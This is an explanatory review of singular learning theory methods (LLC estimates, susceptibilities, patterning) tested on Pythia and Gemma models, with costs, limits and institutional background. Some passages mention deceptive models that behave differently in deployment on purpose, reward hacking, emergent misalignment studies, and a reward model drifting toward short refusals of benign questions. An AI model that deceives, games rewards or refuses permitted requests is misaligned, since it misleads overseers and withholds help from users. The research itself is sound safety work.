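Most of the evidence so far comes from networks with a few million parameters, far smaller than the language models that matter most for alignment. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. Larger models should in principle need more samples, but Timaeus found that a few hundred from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements. Adaptive step sizes like those of the RMSProp sampler improved the results and made them less sensitive to the settings. Timaeus had not yet established whether the techniques would scale to frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

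Consistent measurements can still be wrong, because every chain starts at the same trained parameters, takes the same number of steps and is pulled back toward that starting point with the same strength. A bad choice of settings therefore affects all the chains alike. Exact values are available for linear networks but not for transformers, so estimates for transformers need some other kind of check.

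### Compressing the Pythia models

One possible check is how far a model can be compressed. This also matters for security, because a thief who steals a model has to copy its weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the LLC with the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, one judges a model by the length of a two-part message, which first describes the model and then encodes the data with the model's help. They prove that some code exists whose message is longer than the ideal one by

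λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n

plus a bounded term, for n independent samples from a distribution that the model can represent. This is the complexity penalty in Watanabe's free energy formula, so a lower learning coefficient means a shorter message.

They then give a less formal argument about quantization, which means rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. Rounding to a grid of spacing h places the weights somewhere in a cell of volume h^d, where d is the number of parameters. The settings whose loss rises by less than ε fill a volume of about ε^λ. If the cell's volume must not exceed that, the number of bits needed per weight is about

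(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

Making the tolerance 16 times stricter takes 2 more bits per weight in a regular model, where λ/d is 1/2, but only 0.4 more if λ/d is 0.1.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They estimated the LLC with the RMSProp version of SGLD. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more levels, and the relation was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98). Other loss thresholds gave similar results. Models with a higher LLC also tended to compress less well under other kinds of compression, but the relation was looser.

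An estimator that returned mostly noise would not produce such lines. However, the LLC and the number of levels both rise during training, and any quantity that grew steadily would show some correlation with the number of levels. The researchers also fitted the straight lines to only some of the checkpoints.

The experiment matches the theory less closely than the R² suggests, because the formula describes an ideal code and the experiment used a uniform grid. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is u². To make the tolerance 16 times stricter, an ideal code uses 2 more bits for u and none for v, an average of 1 bit per weight, as the formula gives. A uniform grid uses 2 more bits for each. For small errors, rounding every weight to a grid of spacing h raises a quadratic loss by about h²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. The LLC estimate also follows the trace when localization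 is strong. Both measurements could therefore be tracking curvature, and the main results don't include a curvature measure for comparison. A rise of 0.5 in the loss is also far from the limit of small ε in which λ is defined, since it lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 40%.

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true LLC. All five worked at Timaeus or the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study. The result is good evidence that LLC estimates in large models carry information about the network, but it doesn't show that this information goes beyond curvature.

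### Correcting a reward model

The other large-scale result is about steering. A reward model scores responses by how much people would prefer them, and developers use the scores to train language models. Many reward models favor long or heavily formatted answers, regardless of content. In open preference datasets, people chose the longer of two responses 56–63% of the time, and training amplifies this mild imbalance.

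In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to this problem. They trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, as a reward model on 74,508 pairs of responses. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in several styles. In its Easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more formatted than the incorrect one. In the Normal comparisons the styles match, and in the Hard comparisons the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted. A model biased toward length does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

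For every training pair, they estimated how extra weight on that pair would change the expected loss on each of the three groups, using the covariance formula for susceptibilities. They set a target that raised the loss on Easy and lowered it on Normal and Hard, calculated the smallest change in the weights that would achieve it, and trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and for these they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. In a second version they set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs:

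| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, one target for all subjects | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, separate targets by subject | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With one target, the new model was less biased by style, and the gap between its accuracy on Easy and Hard shrank from about 45 points to 17, as intended. But it was no better at judging content. Accuracy rose on Hard and fell on Easy, with no overall gain. It hardly changed on the Normal comparisons, which are the cleanest measure of whether the model recognizes correct answers because style gives no clue there.

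The researchers both targeted RM-Bench and tested on it. They also evaluated the models on RewardBench 2, but they had consulted it when choosing the targets, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. They compare their gain of 14.2 points on Hard with the gains from SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features while the model runs and needs no retraining. SteerRM's best gain was 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 when its developers chose the features using samples from RM-Bench. Those figures come from different reward models, so they only show that the two methods are roughly comparable.

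Wang and colleagues included a control that the earlier induction experiment lacked, reweighting the pairs by length alone at the same overall strength. The resulting model overshot, with higher accuracy on Hard than on Easy, and lost much more on RewardBench 2. The susceptibilities therefore provided information that a simple rule about length did not.

They also used the weights to explain a side effect. On safety questions that the model should answer, accuracy in the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. They traced much of this drop to about 2,100 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this by ablating those pairs.

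The weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a Llama model. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that the weights reflect something about the data and not only about one model. If so, the success depends less on the geometry around one set of trained parameters.

Patterning doesn't require an LLC estimate, and statisticians derived the covariance it relies on in the 1990s without SLT. The program's contribution is a proof that the estimator is consistent in a suitable limit. Subject to the caveat about the benchmark, the study is good evidence that the steering method works at a useful scale. It is weaker evidence that singularities explain why the method works.

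### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

The strongest outside test of the component measurements comes from three computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) first worked out, without using the LLC, how a language model performs a task, then checked whether LLC-style measurements agreed.

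The model is Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints. Each of its 16 layers has eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately. The model has 144 components, counting each head and each MLP as one. The task is to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket that fits is ")". An algorithm solves this with a stack, a list of the brackets still open, so the researchers know exactly what a correct network has to keep track of.

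Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task. With four types of bracket, its top prediction at the end of training was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets alone, the correct one ranked first 86% of the time.

They removed each component in turn, then restored components to a damaged model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct bracket over a wrong one. Attention patterns, path patching and other standard tests gave roles to 26 components:

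| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 | Encode the current token |
| 2 | The MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 | Update the stack |
| 3 | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | Read which type of bracket has to close |
| 4 | The MLP of layer 11 | Convert the type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 | Shape the final prediction |

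When the 24 directions that encode the stack were deleted from the outputs of the stage 2 components, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the stack information, and it provides an independent check on the geometric measurements.

### Staying where the predictions hold

An LLC estimate is supposed to describe the settings around a network that behave almost as the network does. If the sampler moves to settings where the model's predictions have collapsed, the estimate describes something else. Ji and colleagues therefore set explicit limits. They accepted a changed setting only if it met all of these conditions, both on the closing brackets and on all tokens in the test strings:

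- The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02 nats.
- The loss changes by at most 0.1 nats.
- Accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points.
- No weight matrix moves by more than half the typical size of its weights.

They also checked the points a quarter and half of the way to the new setting, so that a jump across a region of high loss would not count. They changed one component at a time. They measured the loss as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, as in Furman and Lau's training runs.

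To draw settings, they added random noise to a component's weights, with a standard deviation r measured as a fraction of the typical weight in each matrix. They did this for the 26 circuit components and seven others at every checkpoint. All 256 draws stayed within the limits in 99.96% of cases at r = 0.025, but in only 52% at r = 0.2.

### From curvature to a soft count

Localization reduces what each direction contributes to an LLC estimate. Summed over independent directions, with their curvatures μ taken from the Fisher information matrix, a perfect sampler's estimate near a minimum is

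½ · Σ τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ)

where τ is the inverse temperature, written nβ in earlier formulas, and r sets the localization, with γ = 1/r². A direction adds nearly ½ if μ is much larger than 1/(τr²) and almost nothing if it is much smaller, so the sum is a soft count of the constrained directions, the ones in which moving the weights changes the predictions noticeably. David MacKay used twice this quantity in 1992 as the effective number of parameters of a network.

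Three invented directions illustrate how the count depends on τr²:

| Curvature μ | τr² = 1 | τr² = 1,000 | τr² = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.250 | 0.4995 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 0.005 | 0.455 |
| Total | 0.046 | 0.750 | 1.454 |

At τr² = 1 the total is close to half the sum of the curvatures, so it depends mainly on the steepest direction. Ji and colleagues call this half-sum the Fisher trace. At τr² = 1,000,000 all three directions count almost equally. At higher values the total would level off at 1.5, the true LLC of this example.

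Pythia-1B has no such plateau. Ji and colleagues estimated the Fisher spectrum, the distribution of curvatures, for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. Each tenfold increase in τr² from 10,000 to 1,000,000 multiplied the count by about 4, and beyond that the count grew even faster. The curvatures run down to about 10⁻⁹ without a gap, so each increase brings more directions into the count. Vaintrob had raised the same objection about trained weight matrices. A single LLC reported for a component of this model is therefore a count at a chosen resolution.

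They also measured how much of the estimate comes from the non-quadratic parts of the loss, because SLT's claimed advantage over curvature lies precisely where curvature vanishes. At τr² = 10,000, this part was typically about 0.03% of the estimate, and below 0.33% in 90% of cases. Within the limits they set, the Fisher spectrum almost entirely determines the LLC estimate.

The small region partly explains this result. Any smooth loss looks quadratic at close range in the directions that have some curvature, and the draws in this test moved each weight by only 1% to 3% of its typical size. A direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power matters only at larger distances. When the researchers sampled Pythia-1B at 40% of the typical weight size, the excess over the quadratic estimate was 2% to 11% for most of the heads they tested, and at some checkpoints it exceeded 30% for MLPs. But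 at that distance the MLP samples had left the region where the model keeps its predictions, so they no longer represented the trained network.

### Geometry compared with ablation

Ji and colleagues then compared the geometric measurements with ablation, measuring each component's effect by the divergence between the predictions of the intact and damaged models. They used rank correlations, which are 1 when two measurements put the cases in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They also adjusted for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, since many quantities change together during training.

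From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. Most of this correlation reflects the whole model changing at once. When the researchers replaced each component's ablation curve with the median curve across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. With a random other component's curve, it was 0.26. The trace is therefore a better guide to when the model is changing than to which component is changing.

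A further experiment helps explain this. The researchers built hybrid models that took a component's own weights, the layers before it and the layers after it from different checkpoints. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes in its trace, while later layers accounted for 44% and earlier layers for 35%. This is a reason to be cautious about reading a component's curve as a record of that component's development, as much of the work on refined LLCs does.

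The soft count at τr² = 1,000,000 was more specific, as its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and only 0.13 with the median curve. But the correlation with ablation effect was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it.

The formula shows how this can happen. If the curvature in one direction rises from 0.1 to 1 at τr² = 1,000, that direction's contribution to the trace increases tenfold, but its contribution to the count rises only from 0.495 to 0.4995. Ji and colleagues conclude that components of the circuit became more important along directions that the data already constrained. A count can't register this kind of growth, and neither can the true LLC, which doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. This is a serious drawback for tracking how a capability grows, since the measurement may respond when a component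 starts to matter but not as it becomes more important.

The measurement that agreed best with ablation was the curvature of the loss as one scales a component's whole output up or down. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. This is less impressive than it sounds, because both measurements scale the same output, one by a small amount and the other to zero. Once the researchers adjusted for this curvature, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relation to ablation (0.07).

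The results were weaker for groups of components. The eight heads of layer 0 can partly replace one another, so removing all of them often does much more damage than the eight separate removals would suggest. Changes in the sum of their traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the separate effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight. For pairs of components, a measure of how changing one alters the response to the other weakly tracked the interaction in their ablations. The correlation was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit on three fresh sets of inputs, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

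### How far SGLD moves the weights

Most published LLC estimates come from SGLD without explicit limits on where the chains may go. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on five components and the whole model, at four checkpoints, using the standard settings of the program's own software (localization 100, nβ 636). After 160 steps, the typical weight had moved by 3 to 7 times its original size, depending on the step size. None of the 48 chains ended within the limits, and the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. The researchers calculated that keeping the chains inside would take a localization of about 700,000. The loss would then barely affect the samples, so the result would reflect only the pull toward the starting point.

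They also ran a much wider sweep with weaker localization, where the consequences are clearer. For the whole model at the last checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 nats to 10.6, close to the 10.8 expected from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens. If every chain ends near the same high loss, the estimate is a constant minus the trained model's loss. Over all 154 checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss, though the correlation was weaker when they used only checkpoints from step 2,000 on. A researcher might mistake the LLC's rise during training for growing complexity, when it mostly reflects the falling loss.

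In this sweep, the estimates for single components did rise as the model learned to represent the distance to the last open bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after adjustment, while none of the measurements inside the region did. But the correlation was only 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so the estimates can't show when the skill formed.

The test does not settle whether the program's large-scale estimates have the same problem. Ji and colleagues used plain SGLD, while Urdshals and colleagues used the adaptive version, which sets the noise for each weight separately. Step size also matters, because when noise dominates, the distance grows with the square root of the product of the step size and the number of steps. With the step size that Furman and Lau used for their largest linear networks, 160 steps would have moved the weights of Pythia-1B by only about 0.13 times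 their typical size, but the 50,000 steps of Furman and Lau's longest chains would move them by more than twice their typical size. A smaller step therefore helps only if the chain is also short, and a short chain underestimates the LLC. Reporting the loss and displacement of the samples alongside each estimate would be a simple safeguard.

### From synthetic brackets to natural text

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with a sampler that accepts or rejects each step exactly, and ranked all 144 components by their LLC estimates. This ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by ablation on synthetic brackets. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and was slightly negative among attention heads alone.

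The natural text is a less precise test because it had only 177 brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings. The researchers also hadn't identified the circuit on natural text, though the comparison covers all the components and doesn't depend on the circuit. The correlations depend on the choice of units. They rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text when the researchers allowed every weight the same absolute change, instead of a change proportional to the typical weight in its matrix. The exact LLC doesn't depend on such choices, as Lau and colleagues proved, but an estimate at finite temperature does.

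Both rankings are also, in effect, rankings by curvature. With this test's settings, τr² is only 10, and on the synthetic strings the LLC estimate ranked the components in almost the same order as the Fisher trace did (correlation 0.997). The fall from 0.64 to 0.16 is therefore as much a problem for curvature as for SLT, and it doesn't show which would do better on natural text.

Ji and colleagues list most of the study's limits themselves. It covers one model and one synthetic task, which the model performs only partly, and it depends on a fixed choice of units. A second set of inputs gave nearly the same trajectories for 33 components, so the numbers are unlikely to be noise, but other models and tasks could behave differently. The study is a preprint, and Ji and colleagues disclose that generative AI tools helped with the software, experiments and writing. They present their results as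 a correspondence between SLT and circuit analysis, a more favorable interpretation than the weak results inside the circuit suggest.

### The standing of prediction 5

The evidence that the program's results still hold in large pretrained models is mixed. Steering has the strongest support, because patterning changed a 9-billion-parameter reward model in the intended direction and did better than a length-based rule. The component measurements have weaker support. In Pythia-1B, geometry and ablation are related, but much of the relation is a trend shared by the whole model, and the soft count nearly fails for the components whose roles the researchers had established.

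So far, the evidence mostly suggests that LLC estimates don't add to what curvature shows. Inside the region where Pythia-1B keeps its predictions, a table of curvatures gives the LLC estimate almost exactly. The estimate can still be useful, because the soft count was more specific to individual components than the trace, and sampling may be a convenient way to obtain that count. But MacKay's formula would give the same number without singularity theory. The Pythia-1B study therefore supports Vaintrob's view that the program's measurements are sound statistical physics even if singularities don't explain them. To defend the claim that singularities do explain them, the program would need a large model in which the LLC estimate and the Fisher spectrum disagree while the samples still preserve the model's predictions, and an ablation whose results match the LLC estimate rather than the Fisher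 spectrum.

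## What stands between the program and frontier models

The largest network the program has sampled in the studies described so far is the 9-billion-parameter reward model. Early in 2025, Timaeus planned to reach tens of billions of parameters that year, and possibly hundreds of billions. It also hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements on frontier models within 6 to 12 months. Judging by the published work, it met neither target. Limited compute is the most obvious reason, but probably not the most serious one.

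### How much compute an estimate takes

Each SGLD step needs a forward and a backward pass for every item in its batch, so an LLC estimate needs chains × steps × batch size forward passes and as many backward passes. In the reward-model study, a realistic example for a large network, Wang and colleagues ran 4 chains, took 100 samples from each with 30 steps between samples, and used 16 preference pairs per batch. That makes 4 × 3,000 × 16 = 192,000 forward and backward passes. Training the reward model took one pass over 74,508 pairs, so the sampling needed about 2.6 times as much compute as the training.

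Measuring susceptibilities also required evaluating the loss of every training pair at each of the 400 samples, which added 29.8 million forward passes. The whole measurement took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips. A backward pass takes roughly twice the compute of a forward pass, so the sampling made up only about 2% of the total. A plain LLC estimate needs only the sampling and would have taken roughly 40 GPU-hours. Repeating the measurements at 154 checkpoints, the number available for Pythia, would take about 6,000 GPU-hours for the LLC and 308,000 for the susceptibilities.

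For a frontier model it is easier to compare sampling with pretraining, because both grow with the size of the model. Suppose developers pretrain on 10 trillion tokens, and the sampler again uses 192,000 sequences, each 1,000 tokens long:

| Measurement | Tokens processed | Share of the pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| LLC of the whole model, one checkpoint | 192 million | 0.002% |
| LLC of the whole model, 154 checkpoints | 30 billion | 0.3% |
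| LLC of each of 144 components, 154 checkpoints | 4.3 trillion | 43% |

The whole-model curve takes little compute but is the least useful, since Murfet expects transitions in large models to be confined to some of the weights and some of the data. Tracking individual components takes far more compute, and a frontier model has many more of them than the 144 in Pythia-1B. Freezing the rest of the network while measuring one component saves only part of the backward pass.

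The table also assumes that chains don't need to get longer as models grow, which fits Timaeus's experience so far. But the longest chains in the tests on linear networks ran for 50,000 steps. At that length, the share in the second row would be about 5%, and the share in the third about seven times the pretraining run. Memory seems to be a smaller problem. Sampling needs more memory than training, but Timaeus found that the standard ways of splitting a model across chips make this manageable.

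Researchers could reduce the compute by sampling a whole layer at once, or by estimating the LLC only around checkpoints where a less compute-intensive signal changes. They could also measure a small model and apply the result to a larger one. Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this last approach. Their Gemma data weights raised accuracy on the Hard comparisons by 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version, almost as much as in the original, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. The approach could therefore work within a family of similar models. But this evidence is about data weights, and an LLC curve might not carry over in the same way.

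### Settings that do not carry over

Anyone who measures a new model has to choose the temperature, localization and step size again. A grid search over all of them quickly becomes impractical for a large model, as Timaeus points out. The choices that researchers have made so far differ enormously:

| Model | Parameters | nβ | Localization | Curvature at which a direction counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
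| Two-layer language model (Baker and colleagues) | 3 million | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Pythia-1B at the program's standard settings (Ji and colleagues) | 1 billion | 636 | 100 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 reward model (Wang and colleagues) | 9 billion | 300 | 50,000 | 167 |

The last column is the localization divided by nβ, and directions with much less curvature than that contribute almost nothing to the estimate. The rows are not strictly comparable, because curvature depends on the scale of a model's weights and the Gemma run was for susceptibilities instead of the LLC. But the values differ by a factor of about a thousand, so two groups who report the LLC of two models may be measuring quite different things. The standard settings are also not a safe default, because they let the chains leave the region where Pythia-1B keeps its predictions.

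Researchers need a rule that derives the sampler's settings from the model. One candidate is to limit changes in the model's predictions, as Ji and colleagues do, because anyone can apply the same limits to any language model. They also chose their settings on six of the 154 checkpoints and calculated their statistics on the other 148, which makes it harder to adjust a measurement until it gives the expected result. The adaptive samplers that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend make the step size less of a problem, but the user still has to choose the temperature and localization.

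Theory doesn't yet help much with the choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SGLD with a constant step size has a bias that doesn't vanish no matter how long it runs. No one has worked out the bias of the susceptibility estimator at realistic dataset sizes.

Steering adds a further difficulty because patterning inverts the estimated responses, which can turn a small error into a large one. If the true response is 0.01 and the estimate is off by 0.005, the inverse could come out as 67 or 200 instead of 100. Elliott and Murfet have shown that a standard correction, adding a small constant before inverting, fixes this in theory. Wang and colleagues used the uncorrected inverse and didn't test whether the correction would change their results. The test would be fairly easy, since they could reuse the susceptibilities they already have.

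### Mixture-of-experts models and long reinforcement learning

The large models in these experiments, Pythia, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, are dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent large models are instead mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to only a few of many parallel blocks.

Watanabe's theorems require a loss without jumps, but in a mixture-of-experts model a tiny change in the weights can switch a token from one expert to another and make the loss jump. The more immediate practical problem is that each expert processes only a fraction of the data. Suppose a direction in one expert's weights has curvature 640 on the tokens that reach it, and the router sends it one token in 64. Its curvature on the whole dataset is then 10. At the settings of the Gemma run, that direction would contribute 0.03 to an LLC estimate, instead of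 the 0.40 it would contribute if the expert handled every token. A specialized expert would therefore look almost unused in the estimate, although its exact LLC would be unaffected.

Estimating a refined LLC for each expert on its own tokens would probably fix this. Researchers outside the labs could test this fix on open mixture-of-experts models.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks is harder. Developers now train models on long sequences of actions, such as writing code, running it, searching the web and reacting to the results. The regret-based version of the theory reuses recorded episodes by reweighting them. This worked for a mouse in a small maze, but the weights become extreme over long episodes. If a nearby setting of the parameters is 1% more likely to choose each token the agent chose, an episode of three tokens counts 1.03 times as much, one of 1,000 tokens about 21,000 times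 as much, and one of 10,000 tokens about 10⁴³ times as much. A single episode would then determine the estimate.

Running new episodes for each SGLD step avoids the reweighting, but with the reward-model study's sampler settings it would take 192,000 episodes per checkpoint. If each episode takes ten minutes of interaction with tools, that is 32,000 hours, although many episodes can run in parallel. The theory also assumes that luck can't make an episode better than the best policy's average, which is hard to guarantee when the tools include live websites. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues opened this line of work, and a test with a small language model and a simulated tool would be a natural next step. Hoogland skipped reinforcement learning, among other topics, in his 2025 talk setting out the program's case, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*.

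### Access to checkpoints and data

Pythia suits this research because its checkpoints and training text are public, while frontier developers rarely release either. Developmental interpretability needs the intermediate checkpoints in particular, since nobody can reconstruct a training run from its final model.

Some measurements need less than this. The loss that Ji and colleagues used, for example, requires input text but not the model's training data. A lab could therefore let outsiders measure its checkpoints without sharing its training data, or run the estimator itself and share only the numbers. Patterning needs the training data because it assigns a weight to each training example.

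Resolution, the institute that Timaeus joined, expects frontier models to become harder to access. Its launch announcement predicts that some will not be widely available until long after they are developed, and that labs may refuse to share them with organizations that haven't invested heavily in security. A lab might also be unable to share a model if others have a say in who gets access. Resolution hopes a larger organization can spread security spending over many projects.

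The founders acknowledge that they could have gained access to frontier models by joining a lab. They stayed independent partly because they may find that alignment is harder than people assume, which would be easier to say loudly from outside. They also believe that safety research inside the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Their choice is reasonable, but it means the program relies on the cooperation of companies whose practices it might criticize.

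### From measurement to safety

Hoogland observes that every alignment technique in use is ordinary deep learning with different data. Training on examples of helpful answers is instruction tuning, and reinforcement learning against human preferences is the method behind most chatbots. Alignment then depends on knowing how data affect a model. This is difficult because, as in the coin example, models with the same training loss can behave differently in deployment, and a deceptive model might do so on purpose. He proposes using the geometry of the loss to tell such models apart and to choose data that lead training to the intended one.

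Watanabe's result on generalization assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training set, so it doesn't cover the safety problem, which concerns data that differ from the training set. To handle changed data, Hoogland proposes expanding the model's expected behavior as a series in the size of the change. Susceptibilities are the first correction, and he suggests that a few higher terms may be enough, as they often are in physics.

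Susceptibilities may miss the cases that matter most, for two reasons. First, they are computed from a local posterior, which contains only parameter settings near the trained one. They therefore describe how the present solution responds to small changes in the data, and don't reveal a different solution elsewhere in parameter space that further training might reach. Second, a susceptibility measures the response to data that someone has specified. If a model misbehaves only on a cue nobody has thought of, its response to any dataset researchers had collected would not show this.

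**Choosing data.** The reward-model study is the closest work here to a safety experiment. Length bias is a mild problem, but Wang and colleagues argue that it is a useful test, because developers who can't control trivial behavior have little reason to expect to control important behavior. With a single target, accuracy on Hard rose by 36.0 points for chat and 13.7 for mathematics, but only 0.3 for code.

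As a side effect, the new reward model more often preferred a short refusal to a proper answer when a question only sounded alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Resetting the weights of the pairs responsible shrank the drop on the Easy comparisons from 44.1 points to 13.3 and left the gain on Hard intact. Setting a separate target for each subject avoided nearly all of the drop but caused a larger loss on the second benchmark. The researchers diagnosed the failure and mostly corrected it, but they measured only the reward model. Testing whether the change makes a chatbot safer would require training one with that reward model.

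They name reward hacking as the next goal and expect it to be harder. RM-Bench provides a clean comparison because it changes the style of an answer while keeping the content fixed. Flattery and reward hacking are probably more entangled with real quality, which makes a similar comparison harder to build.

A geometric signal would show developers when and where to look for a newly forming capability or disposition. Researchers can compute it automatically for every component and checkpoint, whereas they have to work out circuits by hand for one task at a time. But Ji and colleagues point out that the signal can't by itself identify which computation has changed.

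Nobody appears to have published an LLC measurement of deception, reward hacking or similar behavior in a language model. Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data such as insecure code can start to behave badly on unrelated questions, would be a good test case. The change happens during a short fine-tuning run, so researchers can save as many checkpoints as they like.

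Earlier studies using other methods had reported sudden transitions in a model's internal representations as it became misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment and found that these transitions don't consistently track the models' behavior. They also found that the apparently rapid recovery of misaligned models largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Their measurements concern LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small matrices to a frozen model, so they are not evidence against the LLC. Their result is still a warning, because the claim they tested has the same form as the program's own and failed over repeated runs.

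In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for a better-behaved model with similar training loss, and found no strong example. If SLT's picture of competing solutions applies here, changing the schedule was not enough to move between them, which at least agrees with the program's view that data have more influence than the schedule. They also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Part of the disposition is therefore already present when fine-tuning starts, and monitoring only the fine-tuning run might miss its origin.

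**Flagging anomalies.** Anomaly detection aims to notice when a model reaches an answer by an unusual route, even if the answer looks normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* applies localized influence functions to this problem, so at least here the program's tools have been used on a task that safety researchers care about. The method compares losses across samples and doesn't need the LLC. In a smaller example, the reward-model study found 2,504 training pairs with exactly the same susceptibilities. Their prompts had been cut off, which left the two responses in each pair identical. The anomaly was real, but comparing the two responses directly would have found it in seconds.

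Even if all these uses worked, SLT couldn't specify the behavior people want, a limit the founders themselves describe. In the words of Resolution's launch announcement, SLT "might give us the knobs", meaning the moments in training when an intervention would have the most effect.

In the reward-model study, for example, the target was a list of three numbers, 2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard, which Wang and colleagues chose after trying several. They used the theory to turn those numbers into weights for 74,508 pairs, but it could not help them choose the target. The side effect on refusals occurred because the target was too crude. Resolution hopes to get the settings from scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. In one such method, two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Scalable oversight has its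 own unsolved problems, and no published experiment combines it with SLT.

### Resolution and its grant

The institution behind the program changed in June 2026, when researchers from Timaeus and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, who worked on early language models and reinforcement learning from human feedback at DeepMind and OpenAI. Murfet had given up a tenured post in mathematics to lead research at Timaeus. Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi also came from Timaeus.

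Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, then granted Resolution $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By comparison, Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000, and had about $2.5 million for 2025.

The money can pay for the sampling runs, for engineers to automate the choice of settings and for the security that labs may demand. It won't pay for a frontier model, since Resolution plans no large training runs of its own. Resolution also intends to use the money for areas besides SLT, which may include scalable oversight, game theory and heuristic arguments (attempts to reason about a model's behavior without a full proof). The announcements don't include a figure for SLT.

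The grant reflects Coefficient Giving's confidence in these people and this approach, but it doesn't confirm any prediction or add evidence on LLC estimates. The decision came six weeks after the first conversation, and the founders describe their whole portfolio as bets, "all of which could fail". A funder can reasonably back a program because it might work and few others are trying it.

### Uptake by the labs

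Resolution, whose founders come from alignment theory, said in its launch announcement that no existing nonprofit in the field has yet managed to affect how deep learning works at frontier scale. Timaeus is one of those nonprofits. Neither the launch announcement nor the grant announcement names a frontier lab that uses LLC estimates, susceptibilities or patterning, although a lab could use them without saying so publicly. The program has more standing among researchers. Barez and colleagues list developmental interpretability as one of six main orientations in interpretability research.

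A lab would also have practical reasons to hesitate over patterning, because it could instead address bias in reward models by collecting more preference data and discarding the bad pairs, an approach Wang and colleagues mention. Skywork's developers selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million for their reward models. Their model with 8 billion parameters reached 86.5% on the Hard comparisons, compared with 56.6% for the patterned Gemma model. The two models differ in more than their data, and a lab could combine the approaches. But collecting and filtering data is simpler for a company that can afford tens of millions of preference pairs. Patterning is more attractive where good data are scarce or where nobody can tell by inspection which examples cause the problem.

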